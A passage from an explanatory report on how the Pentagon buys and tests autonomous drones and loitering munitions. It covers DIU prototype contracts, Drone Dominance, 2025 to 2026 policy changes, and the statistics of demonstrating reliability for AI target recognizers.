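Olson gives the usual times and the number of companies left at each step:

| Step | Usual time | Companies | Who tests, and against what |
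|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement and brief | About 10 business days | 20 to 110 or more | Nobody; DIU reads the brief |
| Pitch | Part of the 60 to 90 days to award | 5 to 20 | Nobody, unless the posting calls for a demonstration |
| Proposal and agreement | Award within 60 to 90 days, as a goal | 1 to 5 | Nobody; the two sides agree on metrics |
| Prototype | 12 to 24 months | 1 to 5 | The company, DIU and the military partner, against those metrics |
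| Production | No set time | 1 or 2 | The buying service, under the directive's general testing rules |

The munition could therefore go from a website posting to production talks in about 14 to 27 months. DIU has met its goal for awarding contracts before. In DIU's early years, its contracts took an average of 59 days from a company's first response to signature, according to the U.S. Army's *Speed Contracting*.

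During the prototype phase, the military partner pays for the work and typically helps judge the result, according to *Innovations*, a 2022 article from NCMA, an association of contracting professionals. DIU therefore gets the opinion of the people who will use the weapon earlier than many traditional programs do.

The program manager and the agreements officer then decide in writing whether the prototype has succeeded. Defense Innovation Unit rules let them call it a success if it met the project's key technical goals, satisfied the agreed metrics, or achieved "a particularly favorable or unexpected result" that justifies production. If the agreement called for the munition to recognize nine vehicles in ten and it recognizes seven, but it keeps flying through jamming that brought down its rivals, the two officials could reasonably call that a success. They can also declare part of a project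 successful early, so the Army might order the airframe and the radio while engineers are still working on the recognizer.

If a prototype project succeeds, section 4022(f) allows the government to award the company a production contract without another competition. The only competition for this much larger order is then the original one, which the company won with briefs and pitches before anyone flew its munition for the government.

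Version 1 needs no senior review at any of these steps. Version 2 needs both reviews, but DIU's process has no step called "formal development" to prompt the first, and only issuing the munition to a unit for operational use triggers the second. Directive 3000.09 does not appear in DIU's solicitation rules, so whether the reviews happen depends largely on someone at the Army noticing that the munition needs approval.

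The required review is easiest to miss when a project changes halfway through. DIU's agreements let the two sides add missions by mutual consent. If the brigade asks in month nine for a munition that can search for targets by itself, version 1 becomes version 2 under an agreement whose success metrics were written when a person picked every target. The directive requires a review of such a change, but nothing in the solicitation rules prompts the program manager to request one or to rewrite the metrics.

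### The traditional route

A traditional program starts with a written requirement. A joint review of that document often took more than a year, and a service could not act on it until the review was done. The Pentagon ordered an end to this process in August 2025. Before full engineering work begins at Milestone B, the program office writes a test plan that lists what testers will measure, under what conditions and with how many trials. An autonomous weapon also needs its first senior approval by Milestone B.

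Developmental testing happens alongside the engineering, and the manufacturer builds a small first batch. A test organization within the service but outside the program office then runs the operational test. Federal law bars a major program from going beyond the first batch until that test is complete and DOT&E has reported on it. The law also bars the manufacturer's employees from helping run the test.

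In DIU's process, the program manager, who wants the project to succeed, helps decide whether it has. The brigade's soldiers make the trials more realistic, but they aren't independent judges either, because their brigade asked for the weapon. Relying on these judgments makes sense for a small purchase, since 200 munitions at $5,000 each cost $1 million and a full operational test could easily cost more. It makes less sense for an order of 50,000, which can be justified by the same written finding of success.

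### DIU's responsible AI guidelines

DIU tried to bring questions about harm into its projects. In March 2020 it began working out how to apply the department's ethical principles for AI to prototypes, and in November 2021 it published guidelines as worksheets for planning, developing and deploying a system. One aim was to speed programs up from the start by clarifying goals and acknowledging risks, according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*.

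Eleven companies tried the worksheets in 2022, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's (DIU) *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. Some companies' first answers were too short to assess. One company was reluctant to explain how it checked for unintended bias because it feared giving away its algorithm. A worksheet took roughly two to six hours per stage, which is very little for a weapon, although DIU noted that harm modeling could take much longer. DIU also saw a correlation between companies that understood responsible AI and companies that performed well overall. With only eleven companies, this is weak evidence, but it counts against the view that such work only slows a project down.

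The guidelines were program recommendations, not law. An agreement could oblige a company to complete the worksheets, but completing them required the team only to identify and record problems, not to solve them. Oversight was weaker still after deployment. The Pentagon often lacked both the staff and the tools to monitor the software, relied on the companies to monitor themselves, and rarely set aside money for monitoring. DIU knew of no audit of a deployed AI system anywhere in the department. If the startup retrained the munition's recognizer a year after the sale, the Army would probably have learned of any new errors from the company or from using the weapon in combat.

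It is unclear whether DIU still applies the guidelines. Its 2026 solicitation rules contain no responsible AI criterion, though individual postings can add criteria. Wider policy has moved away from the guidelines. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a January memorandum from the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, Hegseth promised to replace "utopian idealism" in responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism." That passage is mostly about ideological tuning and companies' usage policies, not testing. But Hegseth also told the Pentagon's AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the memorandum, whose main theme is speed.

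### The case for buying quickly

The people who run these programs reasonably argue that troops also die when a weapon arrives late. In February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested about 1,200 mine-resistant trucks. The Pentagon did not start buying them in large numbers until 2007, and in the meantime roadside bombs were the leading cause of death among American troops. A test report can describe the harm a weapon might do if it fails, but nobody writes a comparable report on the soldiers who went without it. In its first request to drone makers under the Drone Dominance program, reposted by BidNet Direct, the Pentagon said traditional requirements and timelines had failed to support the needs of troops.

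The argument is stronger for drones because opponents keep changing their tactics. If an opponent moves its jamming to new frequencies every few weeks, a two-year test campaign will mostly show how the weapon performs against jamming that is no longer used. Hegseth drew this lesson from Ukraine when he called for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

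Speed can also help testing. DIU's director, Owen West, told the Senate that companies winning Drone Dominance orders work with frontline testing units and revise their products in cycles of weeks or months rather than years (West, 2026). Suppose the munition's abort command sits in a menu that soldiers cannot use with gloves on. An engineer who visits the unit every month will hear about it in the first month, when the fix is a small change to the screen. A traditional operational test might reveal it in the sixth year, after the company has set up its production line and written the training manuals.

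I expect this to work best for faults that users can see, such as a short range or a lost link, which soldiers will notice on the first day.

Users are much less likely to notice that the recognizer mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher once in 500 searches, and with monthly software releases the version may change before anyone has run 500 searches. Frequent contact with users would help with rare errors too if somebody recorded every trial flight and pooled the results across versions, but that takes money and staff, which DIU says its customers seldom provided.

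### Replicator and Drone Dominance

Replicator was the first attempt to apply DIU's methods on a large scale. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023, aiming to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. When that period ended in August 2025, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. The Pentagon named some of the systems, including the Switchblade 600, whose operator picks the target, but kept the others secret. In November 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was being formally assessed under the directive. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Replicator's weapons needed senior review or, if so, whether they passed.

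The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group grew out of Replicator and works on software for swarms, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager*. Swarms strain the directive's categories more than single drones do. One operator can pick a target for one munition but hardly for fifty at once, so a swarm that attacks quickly will tend toward version 2 or version 3. Funding is also much larger now. The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $53.6 billion for autonomous drone platforms, according to Scanlon (2026) in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*.

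The Drone Dominance program buys small one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target. In its request to companies for the second round, the Department of War (2026) describes the program as an advanced market commitment. The Pentagon first publishes quantities and prices, then places fixed-price orders with companies whose drones do well enough in a competitive fly-off called the Gauntlet. The orders are worth $1.1 billion over four rounds. This narrows the "valley of death" between a startup's prototype and its first production contract, because the founders can show investors how many drones they could sell, and at what price, if they do well in the Gauntlet.

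The first round took about three months, from an initial inquiry in November 2025 to the fly-off at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February 2026. Travis Metz, who leads the program, said this pace seemed "insanely slow" to commercial entrepreneurs and "recklessly fast" by Pentagon standards, according to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. Hundreds of companies applied, 25 took part and 11 received orders. By the summer, the U.S. Department of Defense had ordered 30,000 drones and planned to order 60,000 more in September. It wants the price per drone to fall from $5,000 to about $3,000 as quantities rise.

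The fly-off has strengths as a test. According to the Drone Dominance Program's website, military operators fly the drones, every company faces the same missions, and a company that loses can enter a later round. The government also sees the product fly before it places a large order, which a traditional development contract does not allow.

Its weakness is that companies will design their drones to maximize the score. Early plans based the score mainly on two missions, according to DefenseScoop: a strike at 10 kilometers over open ground and one at 1 kilometer in simulated urban terrain, each with a dummy payload of at least 2 kilograms. Those missions reward a drone for reaching and hitting what its operator aims at, but not for holding back from the wrong target, unless the organizers put wrong targets on the range and deduct points for hitting them. The rewards for a good score are large.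 In one category of the second round, first place was to bring an order for 8,500 drones and fifth place an order for 4,000, at a target price of $5,500 per drone, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. The difference is worth about $25 million.

The number of flights is also small for judging safety. The 25 companies flew about 800 sorties over four kinds of mission. If the organizers divided these evenly, each company flew about 32 times, or eight times per kind of mission. That may be enough to separate good drones from poor ones, but a failure that happens once in several hundred flights would probably not show up.

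All of these orders count as prototypes under section 4022. DIU's rules limit a prototype project to the quantity needed to prove feasibility or evaluate military utility, and an order for 30,000 drones stretches that limit. The prototype label does not exempt the drones from the directive. They need no senior review as long as an operator picks each target, but every drone that received a later update letting it choose targets would need one, and West plans to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028.

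### What the orders of 2025 and 2026 changed

A series of orders has extended this way of buying to most American drones. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of defense acquisition, and in June he told the Pentagon to buy cheap American-made drones. Hegseth issued the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) in July. In November he reorganized weapons buying under executives who each control a group of related programs and can move money between them.

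The July memorandum rescinded "restrictive policies" on drones and gave combat units authority to buy and operate them. Colonels and Navy captains can now buy and test commercial or 3D-printed drones and train with them immediately, according to Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape*. They may also test autonomous drones in controlled environments, but only non-lethal ones, so a colonel cannot use this permission to test version 2 of the munition with a live warhead.

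The January 2026 AI strategy went further in principle. In it, Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers the department must eliminate. The strategy does not itself cancel any particular test, but it set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive any requirement, including a test, that is not in a statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks."

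Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, not statute, so on a literal reading of the strategy the board could waive it. But the strategy does not name the directive, and the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive senior review, in cases of urgent military need. It is unclear which rule would prevail. The conflict is awkward because the board belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also votes at the first senior review and sets the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. If Congress writes senior review into law, as the Senate's defense bill would, the board could no longer waive it.

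One sentence of the strategy tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment." The memorandum does not define alignment. The phrase may refer to AI systems that do not quite do what people intend, or just to offices that have not yet agreed with each other. On the first reading, the sentence makes one general judgment about a trade-off that varies widely between systems, from software that drafts supply forms, where imperfect alignment wastes some paper, to version 3 of the munition, where it could kill a family on a tractor.

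Other provisions only speed up the process. The Department of War strategy calls for the newest commercial AI models to reach troops within 30 days of public release and for officials to report monthly on how quickly projects deploy. It also favors continuous trials in the field, with feedback from operators within days. These provisions don't cancel any tests, but 30 days leaves little time for testing, and officials who must report on speed but not errors have a reason to keep it short.

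In June 2026 Hegseth put most drone programs under one official, the portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports to the deputy secretary. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) covers small and medium aerial drones, boats, ground robots, counter-drone systems and the software for autonomy and swarming. It excludes existing major programs and the Navy's current medium surface vessel. The manager can direct the services to prioritize particular contracts and to use other transactions.

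The same official sets the safety certification standards for these systems, oversees their operational testing, decides when they are ready for mass production and can halt the fielding of any of them. This could help safety, because a single manager could demand the same test data from every company and stop a bad weapon that no one else had the authority to stop. But a memorandum orders the manager to deliver quickly and calls speed of execution "paramount." An official who runs late because of testing must explain the delay to the deputy secretary every month. The memorandum does not mention DOT&E, and Hegseth had already cut that office from 126 civilian jobs to 30, according to Scanlon. The portfolio manager can also decide what information about the systems is classified, which may determine how much the public learns about test results.

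The orders do not change the statutes. A major program still cannot go into full production without an operational test, and the law of war still binds whoever uses a weapon. The June memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, and it keeps the under secretary for policy in charge of policy on autonomy, though that official must now coordinate with the portfolio manager. But the statute on operational testing covers only major programs and others that DOT&E oversees, and a $5,000 drone that the Pentagon buys from a startup as a prototype will often fall into neither group. Its testing then depends on departmental policy, which the department can waive.

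### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities." The U.S. military services recruit, train and equip forces, and combatant commands use them in war. Special Operations Command is the main exception, since it can also develop and buy its own equipment. The new command would combine the two roles for drones. Hegseth said he wanted to "fuse procurement with operations at scale," according to Vincent.

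A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. West, who is on leave from DIU, leads it with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer. In an open letter in October, they proposed measuring success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a fielded, scalable solution, rather than by paperwork milestones. They also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" (*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). But the proposed measure tracks only speed, so a munition fielded quickly could score well even if its recognizer was poor.

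The command would also change who enforces the directive. At present, a service normally decides whether a weapon needs senior review and submits it, while the combatant commander must ensure the weapon is used only as approved. A command with both roles could buy a munition, classify it as semi-autonomous, and then decide how to use it in combat. It would learn about faults sooner than any service does now because its own troops would be flying the drones, but fewer outsiders could object to its decisions.

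The goal of Project Agincourt is for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memorandum called for consulting Congress on acquisition and service-like authorities by the end of December and nominating a commander by January 7. A new combatant command of this kind needs legislation. If Congress does not provide it, West and Strasiser wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Those authorities might include much of the portfolio manager's power over testing and fielding, since Hegseth created that position by memorandum.

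## How much testing an autonomous weapon needs

Directive 3000.09 requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon but doesn't specify how many tests that takes. Statisticians can calculate the number once someone has decided how reliable the weapon must be and how sure the buyer wants to be that it is that reliable.

### Counting flights without a failure

Version 2 of the invented loitering munition searches an area marked on the map for rocket launchers and attacks what it finds unless the operator aborts. A trial is one flight over a test range with launchers and other vehicles on it. The flight succeeds if the munition hits a launcher and attacks nothing else. If the probability of success, R, is the same on every flight and one flight's result does not affect the next, the probability of two successes in a row is R × R, and the probability of n successes in a row is Rⁿ.

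Suppose the munition flies ten times without a failure. If its true success rate were 90 percent, it would still have a 35 percent chance of such a run, so ten flights prove little. Its chance of 29 clean flights would be just under 5 percent, and a worse munition's chance would be smaller still. After 29 clean flights, testers can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is at least 90 percent. For any other success rate, they need enough flights to bring Rⁿ down to 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure rule:

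n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

| Success rate to show | Flights without a failure | Cost at $5,000 a drone | Cost at $100,000 a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | $145,000 | $2.9 million |
| 99% | 299 | $1.5 million | $29.9 million |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | $15 million | $299.5 million |

Each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, takes about ten times as many flights. The cost figures are based on losing a drone on every flight, and they exclude the range, crews and target vehicles. Even so, cheap weapons are easier to test on this scale. A test with 299 drones would use about 1 percent of the 30,000 the Pentagon had ordered under Drone Dominance by the summer of 2026. Few buyers would spend $30 million to run the same test on a $100,000 munition.

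The same rule can be used to calculate the success rate that a given number of flights demonstrates. If each company in the first Drone Dominance fly-off flew about 32 times, a drone with no failures would have demonstrated a success rate of at least about 91 percent. Eight flights without a failure on one kind of mission would have demonstrated a rate of at least only 69 percent.

The 95 percent confidence level means that a weapon that falls short of the required success rate has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test, not that 95 percent of the drones work. A buyer who accepts 80 percent confidence needs 161 flights without a failure, instead of 299, to show a 99 percent success rate. But the chance of passing a munition that falls just short rises from about 5 percent to about 20 percent.

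The test can also fail weapons that meet the standard. A munition that succeeds in 99.5 percent of its flights, and so fails half as often as the standard allows, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 flights without a failure. Testers can plan a longer test that permits some failures. To show 99 percent reliability, they need 473 flights if they permit one failure and 628 if they permit two.

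Companies would usually rather fix the fault and start counting again. That discards evidence of the software fault, and the fix may not have worked. Repeated restarts are worse. A munition with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 flights has a 5 percent chance of passing the 299-flight test. If its makers try ten times, with fixes that don't make it more reliable, it has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once. A buyer who sees only the last test report would not know about the earlier failures.

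### A new release every two weeks

The rule assumes that the weapon stays the same throughout the test. Suppose the startup releases new software every two weeks. If no evidence carries over from one release to the next, showing a 99 percent success rate for each of the year's 26 releases takes 26 × 299 = 7,774 flights, or about 21 a day. The drones alone would cost $39 million a year at $5,000 each and $777 million at $100,000. If each test took the full two weeks, it would end on the day the next release came out.

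Many updates plainly do not require engineers to restart testing from zero. If they change only the colors on the operator's map, they have no reason to measure the warhead again. But a retrained recognizer can differ from the old one in unplanned ways. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) warns that repeated training runs on the same data may produce different models. Engineers cannot list the changes in behavior by comparing the two networks' internal numbers, so they have to test for them.

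### Why real weapons need more than the formula gives

The formula counts every flight equally, whatever the conditions. Suppose the munition succeeds in 99.9 percent of flights in clear weather and 80 percent in fog. Testers in a desert could easily fly it 299 times without a failure, and that result would be correct for the desert. But in a valley with fog one day in five, the munition would fail about once in 25 flights.

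Weather is one of many such factors. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also lists terrain, clutter, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions, and estimates that the combinations could easily number in the billions to trillions. Even five factors with four settings each make 1,024 combinations, and showing a 90 percent success rate in each would take 29,696 flights.

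With careful planning, testers can cover those five factors in only 16 flights, with every pair of settings, such as fog and snow on the ground, occurring together once. This would catch a fault that appears whenever fog and snow coincide, but would probably miss one that appears in a tenth of such flights or that also requires a low sun.

Testers must also choose whether to count errors per vehicle or per search. If the recognizer wrongly accepts one harmless vehicle in 1,000, and the munition examines 50 harmless vehicles during a search, it has about a 5 percent chance of accepting at least one of them. To lower that chance to one in 1,000, the recognizer can wrongly accept only about one harmless vehicle in 50,000, and showing this takes a test of about 150,000 harmless vehicles without an error. The think tank CNAS (2025) makes the general point that technical measurements of a component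 may not track how well the whole system performs in operation.

The two kinds of recognition error also have very different consequences, since missing a launcher wastes a drone, while mistaking a tractor for a launcher can kill a farmer. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what an assessor can safely conclude from logs that record failures but not their type. Its example is a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a maneuver or intervenes. In an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily twice and fails to intervene when it should twice.

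With a log of that size and four errors of unknown type, the 95 percent upper limit on the munition's rate of wrongful attacks would be about one in 5,500 decisions if all four errors were wrongful attacks, and about one in 17,000 if none were. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious use of coarse data can lead to "dangerously optimistic" conclusions, so assuming the worst about every error may not be safe. Recording the type of each error costs little compared with a flight, so a contract could require it.

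### Unfamiliar scenes, enemies and swarms

Engineers can test an artillery shell at 10 and 20 kilometers and predict its flight at 15, because they know the physics. They have no comparable theory for how a neural network will respond to a launcher under a new kind of camouflage net. The network will still produce an answer, perhaps with a high confidence score. A few hundred flights over one range may include only a dozen different launchers against a handful of backgrounds. Successive video frames of the same truck are nearly identical, so 3,000 frames provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem for safety-critical software, where a long run of successes may mean only that the tests never reached the conditions in which the software fails.

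A clean record can also lose its value when the task changes. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) discusses software that engineers wrote for the Ariane 4 rocket and reused on Ariane 5. They had left three values without protection against overflow. On Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, one of those values overflowed and the rocket was lost. Even if the software had worked on all 116 Ariane 4 missions, that record would not have shown whether it would work on Ariane 5's trajectory.

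Militaries often give weapons new tasks. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, American aircrews learned to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Those crews adapted, but if troops use an autonomous munition against a new kind of target, its software has to adapt without a crew's help, and testers have to find out whether it can.

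Enemies make the problem worse because they look for the weak point. An enemy who learns that a striped tarpaulin hides a launcher from a munition will use more of them, whereas fog does not become more common because a munition handles it badly. The munition's success rate then depends on what the enemy has discovered, and no number of test flights before the war can measure that.

Testers can instead hire people to attack the system. Suppose a team of five with ordinary equipment needs a month to find a pattern that fools the recognizer. That gives a commander a rough idea of how soon an enemy might find one, although the enemy may have more people, or a captured drone to practice on. If the team finds nothing, how much that shows about the system depends heavily on the team's skill.

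Swarms add interactions between munitions. Fifty munitions form 1,225 pairs, any of which might collide, jam each other or chase the same target. Flying one munition 50 times tests none of these interactions. Running 299 trials with a whole swarm of 50 in each would use 14,950 munitions, which cost about $75 million at $5,000 each. The munitions also run copies of the same recognition network, so all 50 may mistake the same bus for a launcher at the same moment, whereas 50 tired gunners will make different mistakes.

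### What the Pentagon's manuals require

The Pentagon has written detailed guidance on much of this. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how. Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A September 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing of autonomous systems, and its companion, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI more broadly.

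The manual's strongest safeguard is a set of test data that the testers keep to themselves. Developers train a model on one set of examples, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers so that both sides can measure the finished model in the same way. The testers' private set must not overlap with those three and must include scenes unlike the training data. A startup that has never seen those pictures cannot have tuned its recognizer to them, even by accident.

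The Department of Defense manual also calls for contracts that give testers access to the training data and the model. If a startup's agreement with the Defense Innovation Unit excludes its training pictures, testers cannot confirm that their test pictures differ from those used to train the network.

Several other provisions deal with changing software. Test plans must state how often the developer retrains a model and which tests follow each retraining. The program manager must define what will trigger new operational testing after fielding. Testers must support ways to detect drift in the data the system encounters, disengage a system that misbehaves, and return to an earlier release or a safer mode. They must also consider the effects of compressing a neural network to fit a drone's small computer, since the compressed network may make different errors from the original.

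Sections 1 to 5 of the manual, which contain its requirements and procedures, set no number of trials and no confidence level. This is defensible, since a jammer and a munition that hunts vehicles need very different amounts of evidence, but it leaves the amount of testing to the test plan, and the people who write that plan may be in a hurry. The manual also does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because the Pentagon considers its test procedures for them immature. A drone that learned its maneuvers by trial and error may therefore have the least detailed test rules. The manual covers all of the Pentagon's standard acquisition pathways and some non-standard systems, but it is less clear whether it covers a $5,000 drone bought as a prototype through an other transaction agreement.

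These requirements, including the rule about withheld pictures, come from a manual rather than a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board could waive them. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) welcome the removal of many old barriers but object that the Pentagon has not built up its ability to evaluate AI at the same pace. They also object that the president's memorandum in June called for reliable, controllable systems without naming an office to ensure this or directing money to the work. They argue that rushed evaluation is self-defeating, because operators will bypass a system if nobody has worked out how it fails.

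### Reusing evidence from earlier releases

Testers can avoid starting from zero with every release by using Bayesian statistics, which combines what they already have reason to believe with what they observe. In a simple form, they count each old flight as a fraction of a new one. If the first release completes 299 clean flights and testers give those flights half weight for the second release, they need 150 new flights instead of 299. Halving the accumulated evidence at every release cuts the year's total from 7,774 flights to 4,049. If testers keep 90 percent of it each time, they need only 30 new flights for each later release, and the total is 1,049.

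Testing with fewer flights makes a bad update more likely to pass. If an update raises the munition's failure rate to one flight in 20, it has a 21 percent chance of getting through 30 flights without a failure, so about one such update in five would reach the troops. With 150 flights, the chance falls to about one in 2,000. The weight given to the old evidence therefore greatly affects this risk, and it depends on a judgment about how much the software changed. A company that needs a sale will tend to favor a high weight.

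Researchers have tried to make this judgment more disciplined with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs the evidence supports, then calculates the least favorable conclusion consistent with them. Salako (2025) uses this method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* to calculate the worst-case probability that software will run without failure. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies it to self-driving cars that move from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer. If the assessor has good reason to believe that failure is no more likely per scenario in the new conditions than in the old, the earlier record reduces the amount of new driving needed.

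The assumption is reasonable for a car that has already coped with winter. It is harder to defend for a weapon, because the enemy tries to make the new conditions worse than the old ones. I would accept it for a change such as a longer-lasting battery, but not for a move to a front with different jamming.

A buyer can also limit what the tests have to prove at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of the Airbus A320 family, which had made more than 62 million flights, while tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. Those tests cannot show that the fleet will fly safely for decades, but they can help justify flying a few aircraft for the first six months. If those months pass without failures, that record helps justify flying more aircraft for longer.

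The same reasoning favors small first orders of munitions. If testers initially consider every success rate equally likely, 299 clean flights imply a 91 percent chance that the next 30 will also be clean, but only a 9 percent chance that the next 3,000 will be. The Army could issue 30 munitions, study every flight, and then issue 300. This works only if somebody records what each munition hit, which is much harder in combat than on an airline route.

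### Simulation and stored tests

A regression suite is a set of old test cases that engineers run automatically on every new release. The startup might keep 20,000 recorded scenes, including every scene that ever fooled the recognizer, and run them all overnight. This is the cheapest way to catch an update that brings back an old fault. But the suite covers only known problems, and engineers who see its results every two weeks will gradually fit the software to it. Even if a release passes every case, the testers still need to try it on the pictures they have kept from the engineers.

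Simulation can create conditions that would be dangerous or expensive to stage, such as a launcher parked beside a school bus in a snowstorm. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends that the government own the simulators, so that a developer's goals do not shape the results, and that the simulators run the drone's actual software. It describes simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. DOT&E likewise says that testers must use live data to validate digital models.

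Engineers can check a simulator by having it predict the results of live flights before they take place. Suppose it predicts that the munition will hit its target in 97 percent of flights, but the munition hits in only 45 of 50. If the prediction were right, a result that poor would occur less than 2 percent of the time, so engineers should look for what the simulator leaves out. If the munition had hit 48 times, the simulator would have passed this check. But 50 flights are too few to confirm a simulated estimate of one wrongful attack in 10,000. Running a million simulated flights can make the random error in that estimate small, but it doesn't correct any errors in how the simulator represents trees, tractors and jamming.

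### Limits and written safety arguments

Engineers can also reduce what they need to prove about the recognizer. A small separate program, which needs no neural network, might keep the warhead disarmed unless the munition is inside its assigned area and within its time limit. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) makes this point about simple safety subsystems in cars, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. These subsystems can avoid machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods and combine that evidence with road tests.

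The Pentagon uses the term "runtime assurance" for software that watches a system and intervenes. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the rest of the system can be certified on weaker evidence if this monitor has been validated. For example, suppose the weapon's recognizer leads it to attack a civilian vehicle in at most one of every 100 searches where such vehicles are present, and planners choose areas where they are present in only one search in 50. The weapon would then make a wrongful attack in at most one of every 5,000 searches. Showing that rate directly would take about 15,000 flights, while showing the recognizer's one-in-100 limit would take 299 flights among civilian vehicles.

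The calculation depends on the planners correctly estimating civilian traffic and on the munition staying where they sent it. The program that limits where the munition can strike relies on the munition's position, which an enemy can falsify by imitating satellite navigation signals. Inside the permitted area, the program cannot distinguish a tractor from a launcher.

The guidebook also recommends keeping critical code separate from the rest, so that changes to noncritical code need only light testing. The startup would then not have to retest its area limits each time it improves the video display. Separating the code helps less with the recognizer, which determines what the munition attacks and is probably the part the company will change most often.

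An assurance case brings these kinds of evidence together in a written argument. For version 3, which has no radio link, the main claim might be that the munition will not attack outside its assigned area. One supporting claim would be that the limiting program works, based on a mathematical proof and test results. Another would be that the munition can determine its position accurately, based on flights under jamming. Whoever writes the case also has to list possible objections, such as false navigation signals, and answer them. A reviewer can then see that the proof does not support the main claim if the munition's position is wrong.

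Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a framework of this kind for fielding useful military AI quickly without overlooking critical risks. The method suits fast purchases fairly well, because after an update the team can revisit only the claims that the update affects. But a well-written argument can make thin evidence look better than it is. According to the guidebook, overall confidence in such a case is difficult to assess, particularly when parts of it rest on subjective judgment.

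### Which claims testing can support

Live flights are a good way to measure how often a weapon works in conditions that testers can reproduce. They can also show which of two products is better, if the difference is large. If one drone succeeds 90 percent of the time and another succeeds half the time, about 20 flights of each will usually show which is better. Telling a 90 percent success rate from an 80 percent one takes about 200 flights of each. Testing can also support approval for a narrow task, such as attacking launchers in daylight on open ground with no civilian traffic. The Department of Defense guidebook calls this task-based certification and compares it to how human operators earn qualifications one at a time.

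Live testing alone is not a practical way to measure very rare failures. Showing that a munition attacks the wrong target less than once in 100,000 flights would take about 300,000 flights without such an attack, and at $5,000 per drone, the drones would cost $1.5 billion. *Certified Control* (2021) cites a similar figure for self-driving cars, which would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that their fatality rate is below that of human drivers. Waymo had driven 20 million miles at the time. It has since driven many times as far, but it could do so by carrying passengers, whereas a munition usually makes only one flight.

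A commander may reasonably accept a weapon without proof of such a low error rate, since artillery and human pilots also hit the wrong things. For a munition that will attack an armored column in an empty desert, 29 clean flights may be enough. They would be poor grounds for using it near a town, because a munition that fails in one flight out of ten could still complete 29 clean flights.

Testers cannot score answers to some questions, such as whether the expected civilian harm from an attack would be excessive under the law of war. They can measure how accurately the munition counts people near a launcher, but the value of destroying it depends on the battle that day. Someone has to make that judgment before launch, or while there is still time to abort.

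## What auditors and official testers have found

Three official bodies check how the Pentagon buys and tests weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the department for Congress, the Pentagon's inspector general audits it from within, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing. Their reviews leave out much of what startups sell.

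### What each office can see

GAO's auditors examine contracts and databases and interview officials. They can determine how long an award took or whether a prototype led to an order, but they do not test weapons themselves. Suppose the Army buys 2,000 of the invented loitering munitions for $10 million through an other transaction. GAO could examine the records because the payments exceed $5 million. But it could learn how often the munition mistook a tractor for a rocket launcher only if someone had recorded those errors.

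GAO and the inspector general have both found that poor data limits what the Pentagon itself knows about its other transactions, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025).

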